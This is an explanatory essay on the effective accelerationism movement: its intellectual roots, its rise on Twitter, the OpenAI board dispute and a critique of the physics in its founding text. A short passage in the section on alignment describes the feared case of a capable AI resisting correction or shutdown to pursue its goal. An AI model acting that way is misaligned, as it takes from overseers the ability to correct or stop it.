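# Ineffective accelerationism and effective accelerationism (e/acc)

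## What are accelerationism and effective altruism?

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and holds that technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), should advance as fast as possible. Ineffective accelerationism is an ironic reversal of that name, with no known founder, manifesto or organised group. The name "effective accelerationism" combines "accelerationism" and "effective altruism". Accelerationism is a family of views that call for intensifying the technological and economic forces of capitalism rather than restraining them. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Accelerationism came out of French philosophy and a circle of British academics, while effective altruism came out of academic ethics and the evaluation of charities. The two had little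 to do with each other before e/acc combined their names.

### Accelerationism

Histories of accelerationism usually start with a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether revolutionaries should instead go further with the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. They thought that markets loosen work, land, family ties and beliefs from their traditional arrangements. For example, a craft that a guild once reserved for its members becomes a job for anyone who will do it at the going wage. They called this loosening deterritorialization and suspected that it had not yet gone far enough.

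Nick Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) cites a precedent in an 1848 speech by Karl Marx, who supported free trade because he argued it would sharpen class conflict and so hasten the revolution. The whole tradition since then has been ambiguous about whether the aim of speeding up capitalism is to end it or simply to have more of it.

Land, a British philosopher, wanted more of it. He taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) there with Sadie Plant. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, describes this small group as a mixture of French theory, cyberpunk fiction and rave culture. Land's central idea comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. A thermostat is a negative feedback circuit because it cuts the heating when the room gets too warm,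 which brings the temperature back to where it was. In a positive feedback circuit, each change produces more change in the same direction. Land holds that capitalism works this way. Wider trade pays for more machinery, which makes goods cheaper, which widens trade again, and each round is larger than the last.

Such a circuit has no goal beyond its own growth. Land accepts that, in his words, capitalism "grows in order to grow" and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates an earlier, blunter line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", to 1994.

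Sources disagree on whether accelerationism is advice or only description. The Argentine magazine 421, in *A Guide to Understanding Accelerationism, the Ideology of the Apocalypse*, insists that accelerationist philosophy does not tell anyone to accelerate anything. It describes acceleration as the condition people now live in and says nobody can go back. Sobchak, however, sums up the CCRU's central idea as a call to speed the machine up through deregulation and smaller government. Land's own essay supports both readings, because he treats the process as beyond human control but also recommends going "further in".

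The British theorist Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its settled name in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), which attacked the French thinkers of the 1970s who hoped to push capitalism into crisis by intensifying it. Noys summed up their attitude as "the worse the better". The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, an account of Noys's research and its influence, credits Noys with coining the term but adds that debates on blogs had already informed its definition. *Nowhere Fast*, a history of the movement by the blogger Xenogothic, attributes the coinage to those bloggers in the late 2000s. The word was probably in use online shortly before Noys's book appeared. According to Xenogothic, the bloggers also meant something narrower than Noys did. They wanted to intensify the discontent that capitalism keeps producing against itself, not markets in general.

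Three branches followed, and they differ over whether anyone can steer.

Left-accelerationists think people can direct technological and economic change. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted "accelerationism", Noys's hostile label, for their own programme, the *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. In an essay for the art journal e-flux, Williams argues that capitalism once drove technology forward but now holds it back, directing research towards slightly better gadgets while culture stagnates and the climate deteriorates. He thinks the left should therefore take over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics and use them for other ends, instead of smashing them or retreating into local politics. Williams also charges Land with overlooking half of what Deleuze and Guattari wrote. They had observed that capitalism reimposes limits on much of what it frees,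 as happened in the 1980s, when Thatcher and Reagan deregulated markets while preaching traditional family values.

Right-accelerationism is Land's position. Land replies that the left branch draws an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration, because anything that can reliably feed acceleration will turn out to be capital. This comes close to making the claim true by definition. The American and Soviet space programmes, whose decline Williams laments, ran on state money and don't easily fit Land's definition. Still, Land was right about the left branch's prospects, since by 2017 it had largely returned to ordinary socialist politics.

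Unconditional accelerationists reject both the left and right programmes. They believe that acceleration is larger than any human project, and that it produces the people who imagine they are directing it.

These factions argued on Twitter and blogs, where short labels were useful, and they became known as r/acc, l/acc and u/acc. People then put other letters or words before "/acc" to name new varieties of accelerationism, some serious and some not. 421 lists z/acc, for "zero", which expects only cosmic ruin, and Cute/acc, which is about cuteness. The form was in use at least five years before anyone announced e/acc, and it was often self-mocking from early on.

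The far-right attackers who hope to bring on social collapse and a white ethnostate also call themselves accelerationists. Their history is separate, although Bohrer (2022) argues in *The Speed of Crisis* that the early philosophy already contained the beginnings of their violence.

### Effective altruism, existential risk and alignment

Effective altruism (EA) starts from the observation that money and time for charity are limited, and that some ways of spending them do far more good than others. Effective altruists try to compare causes before giving, asking how many people a problem affects, how badly, and how much an extra donation would change. In its early years, the movement mostly worked on global poverty and disease, for example by paying for mosquito nets against malaria, and many members still give to such causes. Much of the public first heard of the movement through Sam Bankman-Fried,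 the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor whose exchange collapsed in 2022, as Molly White recalls in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

Part of the movement came to think that the largest problem was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. According to Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in a 2002 paper with engineered plagues, autonomous weapons and AI in mind. The shift from mosquito nets to extinction rests on arithmetic. About eight billion people are alive today, so a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a trillion more people will live provided humanity survives, and their lives count as much as present ones, the same project saves about a million lives in expectation. Hardly any ordinary charity can match that.

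The calculation has a moral weakness and a practical one, and effective altruists disagree among themselves about both. Not everyone agrees that people who may never exist have an equal claim on present resources, and nobody can measure a change of one in a million in the chance of an event that has never happened. But someone who thinks the danger within this century is closer to one in ten than to one in a million can conclude that it deserves attention without counting the trillion future people.

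AI became the leading concern because of the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. Misalignment can arise without malice because developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on something they can measure, such as a score or the approval of human raters. The system becomes good at what is measured, which is not quite what they wanted. In a weak system, this gap is a nuisance that someone fixes. The fear is that a system more capable than its overseers might resist correction, because it will achieve more of almost any goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. The standard illustration is an AI told to make paperclips that turns everything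 within reach, including people, into paperclips.

On this view, speed is therefore dangerous in itself. If AI becomes more capable faster than researchers learn to align it, a slower pace gives them more time. The effective altruism movement has many causes and no single policy on AI, so the common press picture reported in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* oversimplifies it. In that picture, effective altruists want to slow progress toward AGI and accelerationists want to speed it up.

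### What e/acc took and what it rejected

Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous co-founder of e/acc, introduced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, and set out its ideas at more length that summer. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff calls capitalism "a form of intelligence" and credits Land in a footnote with having stressed the same idea. Beff argues that companies, states and other groups compete for resources, that resources flow to the groups most useful to civilisation, and that the economy as a whole therefore learns and adapts somewhat as a mind does. On this view, a regulator working with a crude model of a system too complicated to predict will mostly get in the way. Beff also writes of a coming "technocapital singularity". Technocapital is technology and markets treated as one self-reinforcing process, the same feedback loop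 that Land described. Like Land, who is indifferent to the human body, Beff professes no special allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

E/acc discarded Land's bleakness. His loop has no purpose. "The acceleration isn't progress," Land told Sobchak in 2025, calling it "a kind of entropy with speed attached." Beff, by contrast, believes the process leads towards larger and more intelligent civilisations that carry consciousness to the stars, and that people ought to welcome and assist it. E/acc also dropped the hope, shared by Deleuze, Guattari and the left branch, that acceleration would lead out of capitalism.

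Several people who know the older tradition doubt that the new movement belongs to it. 421 argues that a process whose goals people can choose is no longer accelerationism. Vincent Lê, in Aeon's *The No-Human Future*, thinks that accelerationists who expect technology to lift humanity towards paradise have misunderstood the idea. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, sees more continuity and treats e/acc, which borrows from Land and science fiction, as a sign of how well right-wing accelerationism has lasted. Breland's *Merchants of death*, in Mother Jones, also traces e/acc to Land's writings, but notes that its proponents keep away from Land, whose politics are far to the right. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is an exception and, according to Sobchak, lists Land as a "patron saint".

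E/acc took the first word of its name from effective altruism, but little else. Both movements argue about the fate of civilisation over very long periods, and both assume that extremely powerful AI is close. White regards that shared assumption as the real trouble with them. The blog post *Effective obfuscation* quotes White's argument that talk of paperclips on one side and cures for every disease on the other distracts from harms AI is doing now, such as biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights. This is a strong objection to anyone who uses the future to avoid discussing the present, but it does not show that the assumption is false.

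E/acc's founders also defined themselves by what they rejected in EA. Beff dismissed charitable giving, the practice at the centre of EA, writing that "giving money to charity is a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does. In the post, which Breland's Mother Jones article quotes, he recommended investing in inspiring startups instead. The founders also rejected caution about AI. In a live audio discussion on Twitter in March 2023, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled that they had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and over a wider dislike of people who seek to control others' lives. In the written principles, the objection is more measured and limited to the "anti-AGI factions of EA".

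Beyond the insults, the two sides disagree about whether markets align AI by themselves, according to the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*. If customers abandon products that harm them, companies have a strong incentive to build AI that does what people want, and a separate alignment effort, let alone a slowdown, looks like interference. People who fear misalignment answer that markets correct a product only after it has done harm, which would be too late if AI caused extinction.

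## How did effective accelerationism begin and spread?

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, a feature for live group audio, where a handful of pseudonymous users began meeting early in the Covid pandemic to talk about where the world was going. Nadia Asparouhova, who traced the movement's rise in The New Atlantis, writes that many of them worked for large technology companies and thought their employers unambitious. Pseudonyms let them say so without getting in trouble at work. The two who became best known called themselves Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, and bayeslord, after Bayesian statistics.

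### The launch in 2022

The name dates from 31 May 2022. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces posts in which a user called creatine_cycle wrote "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged Beff, bayeslord and zestular. Zestular replied with the name "e/acc" and what it stood for. The same day zestular, writing as "swarthy", published the first newsletter, which set out the idea in ten numbered points and distinguished it from effective altruism and right-accelerationism. On 1 June Beff tweeted that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. Beff later admitted that the launch announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post.

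Sources disagree about who founded the movement. Know Your Meme names zestular, Beff and creatine_cycle as the users who took credit, although the announcement also tagged bayeslord, and some later accounts credit all four. The Free Press mentions only Beff and bayeslord and reports that they started the movement by hosting a Space in May 2022. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman introduces Beff as the movement's sole creator, but Beff then names bayeslord as co-founder.

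The earliest evidence favours the larger group. Beff's own newsletter that summer referred readers to "the original post by Swarthy", and in a Twitter Space the following March, Beff said he thought someone called Zesty, presumably zestular, had come up with the name. By then Zesty had left Twitter, at least for a time. Later accounts probably mention only Beff and bayeslord because those two kept talking.

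They published the second newsletter, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. Beff presented it as quickly assembled notes from public and private conversations, but it became the movement's main text and is now usually called the manifesto. It based the case for acceleration on thermodynamics, while the first newsletter had relied more on markets and technology.

At first the reaction was small and often unfriendly. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a frequent critic of the industry, called the founders "absolutely bonkers". A joke design for an e/acc flag, posted in June, got about 200 likes over ten months. An about equally popular tweet from October described an e/acc supporter at a meetup who said the point was to let the robots win, kill everyone and explore the galaxy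 without us.

### From late-night talks to profile tags

Bayeslord recalled that the first Spaces drew five or ten people, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. By December 2023, Beff and bayeslord were holding them a few times a week, with up to 10,000 listeners, according to The Free Press.

Bayeslord explained this growth in the March 2023 Space, according to the transcript on diyhpl.us. The founders were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals like those on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, so they posted short principles and hinted at the rest. This gave critics little to attack, and sympathisers recognised beliefs they already held but had no name for. The drawback was that people could join without agreeing on what the movement stood for.

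The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also helped e/acc spread by making AI a matter of public argument. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Anyone who disliked the letter could join e/acc, which was already on the opposing side. That same month the musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, suggested "aligned acceleration" as an alternative in a post that drew over 4,000 likes, though Grimes already had a large following. Grimes also warned e/acc's founders in a Space that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to lobby for regulation.

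Andreessen, who runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the most important recruit. When he joined Beff and bayeslord for the Space in March, he was not sure whether he counted as an effective accelerationist, so he described his view and asked. He said that most accelerationists on the left and right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more technology and growth because the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation. Beff replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen's description had not mentioned thermodynamics, the technocapital singularity or even AI, so a person could evidently belong to e/acc by strongly favouring economic growth.

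By September 2023, Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and so had Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups. The Irish Times reported this, called e/acc the latest obscure philosophy of the technology elite, and advised readers to be wary of it. Others in the industry also took an interest, including Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. Many more of those who adopted the tag were ordinary users. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés counted at least seven sub-labels by the end of the year.

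The movement acquired a logo, designed by an OpenAI employee, and a shop selling hoodies, but had almost nothing else that a movement usually has. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who hoped to find allies in e/acc, could not find any conferences, meetings or foundations. There were some parties, including one of about 65 people organised by a supporter. In November, hundreds went to an e/acc club night in San Francisco, where banners read "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Grimes played there, though she said she disagreed deeply with the movement's ideas.

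### The fight over OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason it gave, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023), left plenty of room for speculation.

Effective accelerationists decided within hours that people afraid of AI had staged a coup. One young entrepreneur called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". "Doomer" is e/acc's derogatory name for someone who fears an AI catastrophe. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected other reactions from that weekend. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday. Beff claimed that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert the company, and advised founders to choose boards that were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".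 The investor David Sacks wanted OpenAI to abandon its non-profit structure.

Much of the press interpreted events similarly, in calmer language. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a division between "doomers" and "boomers", who play down AI's dangers and stress its benefits. The Free Press presented the affair as a contest between effective altruism and e/acc for the soul of Silicon Valley.

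This had some basis. A non-profit board with a duty to humanity controlled a subsidiary that needed investors' money, which made conflict between caution and commerce likely. Two of the directors who removed Altman supported effective altruism, and Columbia Journalism Review noted reports that Helen Toner, a director with ties to the movement, was central to the dispute. Altman had pushed hard to release products and in 2022 had tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me".

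However, the people involved do not fit neatly into two camps. Altman never called himself an effective accelerationist, and he had spent much of 2023 warning politicians that AI might endanger humanity. Lichtenberg put Elon Musk at the head of the doomers, but Beff had praised Musk in March as a model of how to serve civilisation by building things. A University of Edinburgh commentary, *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, called the division overly simplistic and a possible distraction.

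The best evidence against the popular reading comes from a person familiar with the board's thinking, who told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision. According to this source, the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and making himself impossible to supervise. Staff had also accused him of dishonesty. The source was anonymous and may have wanted to make the board look reasonable, but the account matches the board's public statement, which concerned candour. Safety may still have mattered, since a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot enforce a safety policy, but the account makes it unlikely that the directors acted to slow AI down.

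Altman returned the following Tuesday, after more than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A source told The Free Press that almost all of these employees were "of the e/acc mindset", and the article concluded that e/acc was now in control. The threat to resign is poor evidence for that, because an employee could want Altman back out of loyalty, or to keep the company from collapsing, without any opinion on accelerationism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, took the episode to show that competition between companies drives AI and that ideologies of either kind hardly matter.

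The dispute, whatever its cause, made e/acc better known. White, writing in Citation Needed, says the term entered the mainstream in these weeks. In early December, eighteen months after four Twitter users coined the term, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that "effective acceleration" was too dangerous an approach to take with AI.

### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

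In early December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google engineer. Reporters had recordings of Beff speaking in the Spaces that had helped spread e/acc, and of Verdon giving talks under his own name. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared the voices and confirmed that they matched. Verdon said in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the reporters also searched company filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors. Once he saw that they had enough to publish, he announced his identity himself.

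Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest. Verdon objected that he had only reached 50,000 followers and asked where anyone would draw the line. He argued that a pseudonym lets people judge ideas without regard to the author's job or record, and that critics of powerful companies need protection from pressure. He said that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of them and now knew whom to pressure.

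The argument about pressure is serious, especially for employees who criticise their own industry. But the same claim of influence also supports Forbes's decision to name him, because someone who believes he can affect what AI companies do, and who campaigns against regulating them, is a public figure in the ordinary sense. Verdon also ran an AI company, and readers of Beff's arguments for faster AI could not have known that their author had a financial interest in it.

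Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google and then at X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He left after about three years, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors. He founded his company, Extropic, in 2022 and has said he wrote the e/acc manifesto at around the same time.

Extropic's founders had given up on quantum computing because practical machines seemed to keep getting further away, though press reports sometimes call Extropic a quantum computing company. Ordinary computer chips use space, time and energy to suppress the random fluctuations in their circuits. In its launch announcement, Extropic (2023) proposed chips that would use these fluctuations for the calculations behind generative AI (AI that produces text or images). It published the announcement on 4 December, just after the unmasking,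 along with the news that it had raised $14.1 million.

Several investors in that round already had connections to e/acc. They included Tan, Prucha and Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, who had taken part in the March Space. Balaji Srinivasan also invested, and Beff had recommended Srinivasan's idea of founding new countries online in the second newsletter. Verdon, the most prominent critic of AI regulation on Twitter, had money in the same AI business as some of his best-known supporters. This does not prove that the movement was a way of promoting the company, since Verdon kept the two apart in public and the investors may simply have liked his physics.

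Verdon kept speaking publicly after his exposure. In his interview with Fridman, released on 29 December, he defended billionaires, comparing their power to "proof-of-stake voting", a system in some cryptocurrencies that gives more say to those who own more. Fortune (2023) reported the remark and described him as one of the movement's leaders. A week later, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) told readers to expect to hear much more about effective accelerationism.

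### Why it appealed to people outside AI

Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles had nothing to do with building AI, so the dispute about aligning artificial general intelligence does not obviously explain their enthusiasm. Augustus Doricko, then 23, ran Rainmaker, a company that used drones to seed clouds and bring rain to farmland. Prucha made note-taking software. He described GrowSF, a group that campaigns for more housing and better-funded police in San Francisco, as "the first physical manifestation" of e/acc.

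Asparouhova looks to the technology industry's history for an explanation. Until 2016 its workers were used to admiration. After Donald Trump's election that year, politicians and journalists blamed social media companies for damaging democracy, and complaints about rents, addiction and loneliness became harder for the industry to ignore. Some technologists felt guilty and began criticizing their own products. Others concluded that the country had stopped valuing progress, or that San Francisco was badly run, and looked for practical remedies. Asparouhova thinks e/acc gave unapologetic technologists a way to be proud of their work again. Verdon had similarly said he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes".

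In 2022, venture capital funding for startups fell sharply from its peak, and AI was the one part of the industry that everybody was still excited about. Asparouhova uses this mainly to explain why some AI companies seemed to welcome regulation, since being dangerous enough to regulate also implies being important. But it also helps explain why others reacted so badly to calls to slow AI down.

Asparouhova finds it strangest that those calls came from inside the industry. The economic historian Carlota Perez found that new technologies such as railways and electricity tended to follow a pattern in which engineers develop an invention, investors rush in, and society settles how to live with the result only after a bubble bursts. The builders are normally the enthusiasts, but some of the leading AI builders were warning of extinction before the technology had done much visible harm. E/acc was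 a protest against their loss of nerve.

The dates support only part of this account. The pause letter and the extinction warnings came in 2023, so they can explain why e/acc grew that year but not why it began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. The post-2016 backlash came early enough and fits the founders, who were disillusioned employees of large companies. It fits Doricko less well, since he was about 16 in 2016 and too young to miss an earlier era at a technology company. He told The Free Press he was revolting against his own generation's apocalyptic mood, including its fear of climate change. Asparouhova also relies heavily on what the founders said about themselves, so it is not surprising that her account matches theirs.

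Political resentment better explains how the movement began. Beff's tweet of 1 June 2022 already targeted "technocrats and authoritarians". In the March 2023 Space, bayeslord recalled worrying, before the launch, about a 2019 paper in which Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance and world government as protection against dangerous inventions. Bankman-Fried, the EA donor, was then spending heavily on politics, and bayeslord feared that effective altruists might gain the power to put such ideas into practice. Andreessen compared people who want to plan civilisation's future to communist intellectuals. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, ended with a list of enemies that included the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" (Fortune, 2023).

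This resentment did not follow party lines, at least at first. In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. The resentment was also partly practical, because startup founders feared that large companies would use safety rules to shut out smaller competitors. The former founder Antonio García Martínez told The Free Press that they were already doing so. This explanation also covers people outside AI, since someone who makes rain or builds housing has as much reason to dislike permits and regulators as someone who trains AI models.

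A less flattering explanation is that the tag conferred status. Santiago Cortés quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people", and suggests that many ordinary users wanted to associate themselves with Andreessen and Tan. The design theorist Ruby Justice Thelot compared the tag to naming one's university in a profile, but said it also offered a common enemy. White thinks both effective altruism and e/acc gave people an easy way to look like deep-thinking do-gooders. Hendrycks sees e/acc more as self-consolation, calling it "a balm for researchers" who earn enormous salaries automating other people's jobs. His explanation applies only to supporters who work on AI.

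Status cannot have been much of a motive in 2022, when the founders hid their names and spoke to a dozen people in the middle of the night. It became a more plausible motive in 2023, after famous investors adopted a tag that anyone could copy for free. But the tag could only impress people who already thought builders deserved more respect, so the status explanation depends partly on Asparouhova's. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who used the tag, and the tag alone doesn't show whether someone wanted fewer regulations, better company or machines spread throughout the galaxy.

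## What does effective accelerationism claim, and does the physics support it?

Beff's second newsletter promised a "physics-first view" of e/acc, though people could put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles without having an opinion on thermodynamics. The physics separates the movement's founding doctrine from ordinary enthusiasm for technology. Many people think that growth makes life better, but Beff made the stronger claim that growth continues a tendency of matter itself, and that anyone who tries to slow it is therefore working against nature.

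### The argument of the founding text

Beff wrote the newsletter as a loose series of notes. Put in order, its main argument has five steps:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to organise itself so that it captures and dissipates more of that energy.
2. Living things are matter of this kind. They replicate because more copies dissipate energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
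3. Intelligence is a faster version of the process, because it finds useful patterns within a lifetime instead of over many generations. Companies, states and markets carry it out on a larger scale.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations that capture more energy. Beff calls this the "will of the universe".
5. People should help the process along and should not try to slow it or direct it from above.

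Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in a tank of petrol. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees, and it rises when a gas spreads through a room or when heat leaks away. Dissipating energy means turning free energy into heat that can no longer do work. After a drive, the petrol's energy still exists, but as heat in the air, brakes and tyres.

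For the physics, Beff cites work by Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No theorem has quite that name. In the late 1990s, Jarzynski and Crooks each proved a result that *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) places in a wider family of fluctuation theorems. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium. The naming mistake is harmless, but the newsletter also draws a conclusion that the results do not contain.

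### Crooks's relation

According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not decrease. For very small systems this holds only on average, since a few molecules can by luck move towards a more orderly arrangement for a moment. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, derived how rare that luck is:

P_forward(s) / P_reverse(−s) = e^s

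Here s is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. P_forward(s) is the probability that a process produces that much entropy, and P_reverse(−s) is the probability that the same process, run backwards, removes that much.

In Crooks's example, someone pushes a piston into a cylinder of gas at a steady speed, and heat leaks out through the walls. The molecules move differently each time, so the entropy produced varies between runs. In the reverse process, the gas starts settled in the smaller volume and someone pulls the piston out at the same speed. A compression that produces one unit of entropy is about 2.7 times as likely as an expansion that removes one unit. For ten units, the ratio is about 22,000. One joule of heat, enough to warm a quarter of a gram of water by one degree, amounts to more than 10^20 units at body temperature. The ratio is then so large that nobody will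 ever see the reversal, which is why the second law looks absolute in daily life.

Beff writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Crooks's relation does contain an exponential, but it compares a process with its own reversal, while Beff's claim needs a comparison between two different futures. If one process produces 10 units of entropy and another produces 20, the first is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, and the second about 500 million times. Neither ratio measures how often one process will happen compared with the other.

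Burning a wooden table would produce far more entropy than leaving it alone, and a burnt table does not reassemble itself. Yet wooden tables can last for centuries, because wood has to get very hot before it catches fire. How fast a process happens depends on barriers of this kind, which Crooks's relation does not specify.

Jarzynski's result does not support Beff's argument either, because it gives no way to rank possible futures. It lets an experimenter calculate the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states by repeating a change many times and taking a particular average of the work required.

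### England's bound

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied similar reasoning to life. He imagined one *E. coli* bacterium in a warm broth. About twenty minutes later, there are probably two. There is also an extremely small chance that two bacteria will become one, with the other turning back into the food it was made from. England asked how the gap between those probabilities sets a minimum on the heat a bacterium must give off.

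At the level of individual molecular paths, each path is likelier than its reversal by a factor that depends exponentially on the heat released. England grouped the paths that lead from one bacterium to two and averaged over them. Because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, the exact equality for single paths becomes an inequality for the group:

entropy produced ≥ ln (probability of the change / probability of its reversal)

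A change that is a million times as likely as its reversal must therefore produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 14, units of entropy, but it may produce 14 billion. This minimum doesn't imply that living things dissipate as much as possible, just as a minimum wage doesn't imply that employers pay as much as they can.

One of England's own examples is a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to fall apart. He calculated that each copy must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the measured figure is around 10. DNA is much more durable, so copying it equally fast by the same reaction would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction supplies. England thought this might help explain why RNA came before DNA in early life.

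England estimated the minimum entropy that *E. coli* must give off from how long its protein bonds take to break in water, with an allowance for the order that a new cell creates. The minimum came to about 85 units of entropy for each of the cell's 1.6 billion protein bonds. A fast-growing bacterium gives off about 220, less than three times the minimum. England found it remarkable that the bacterium wastes so little. If bacteria were built to dissipate, they would probably give off much more than the minimum.

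The bound also implies that, for a given durability, a replicator that dissipates more has a higher maximum growth rate. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which rederives England's relation by a different route and treats it as serious physics, says a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. It may not actually do so, because the bound sets only the maximum rate.

Even this version may not hold. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but argues that it is not a law connecting dissipation to the growth and decay of living things. The bound concerns a replicator that reverts to exactly the ingredients it came from. If single replicators often did this spontaneously, thermodynamics would require the ingredients to assemble spontaneously at a corresponding rate. Most new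 replicators would then appear without copying, which is impossible for something that depends on copying.

Living things decay into waste, through processes unrelated to copying run backwards. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. When Kolchinsky puts that rate into the bound, the minimum falls to 7.6 units of entropy, less than a cell produces by using one molecule of ATP, its standard fuel. England estimates that the cell actually produces 330 billion units. That is about 50 billion times the minimum, so the bound is true but of no use to a biologist.

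### Do driven systems dissipate as much as they can?

Beff could have made a better case from England's later research. *Self-Replication* concerned matter that has food but no outside force driving it, while *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and co-workers, concerns matter that an outside force keeps driving, for example by shaking it or shining light on it. In this account, a group of particles rearranges itself when it absorbs enough energy to get over a barrier, and is unlikely to go back if it then loses that energy as heat. Over time, the group should pass through organised shapes that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating energy from that particular force. The process doesn't require anything that can copy itself, so it might describe a stage before life.

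This idea, dissipative adaptation, closely resembles the first step of Beff's argument. Beff did not invent this reading of England's work. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the physics of cellular machinery, summarises that work as implying that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation.

England and his colleagues claimed that, under particular conditions, systems tend towards states that suit a particular source of energy, but the newsletter turns this into a rule about the universe. *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture very elegant but leaves open whether it describes real living systems. England's "generalized second law", which Verdon still invokes, is also less new than its name suggests. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some people consider it unnecessary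 because the ordinary second law already covers open systems once the flows of entropy in and out are counted.

Physicists have argued for decades about whether some principle of maximum entropy production exists. In the best-known success, Paltridge assumed that the Earth's atmosphere produces as much entropy as it can and calculated temperatures that roughly matched the measured ones. More recently, *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) treats maximum dissipation as a general principle and argues that it accounts for the emergence of self-reinforcing chemistry and of life.

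However, *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) points out that maximum and minimum entropy principles generally hold only close to equilibrium. Far from equilibrium, where both cells and economies operate, the outcome also depends on how easily a system can move between its states, as with the wooden table. The paper also notes that some living processes are known to work less well at higher dissipation.

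Beff also never specifies which system's entropy the principle would maximise. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) presents a model in which evolution does end at maximum entropy production, but for the whole circuit, including the energy source, rather than for the self-organised structure alone. It concludes that any such principle must specify which entropy it means. If the relevant entropy is the planet's, civilisation may add less than one would expect, because a dark desert turns sunlight into heat about as thoroughly as a field of solar panels does.

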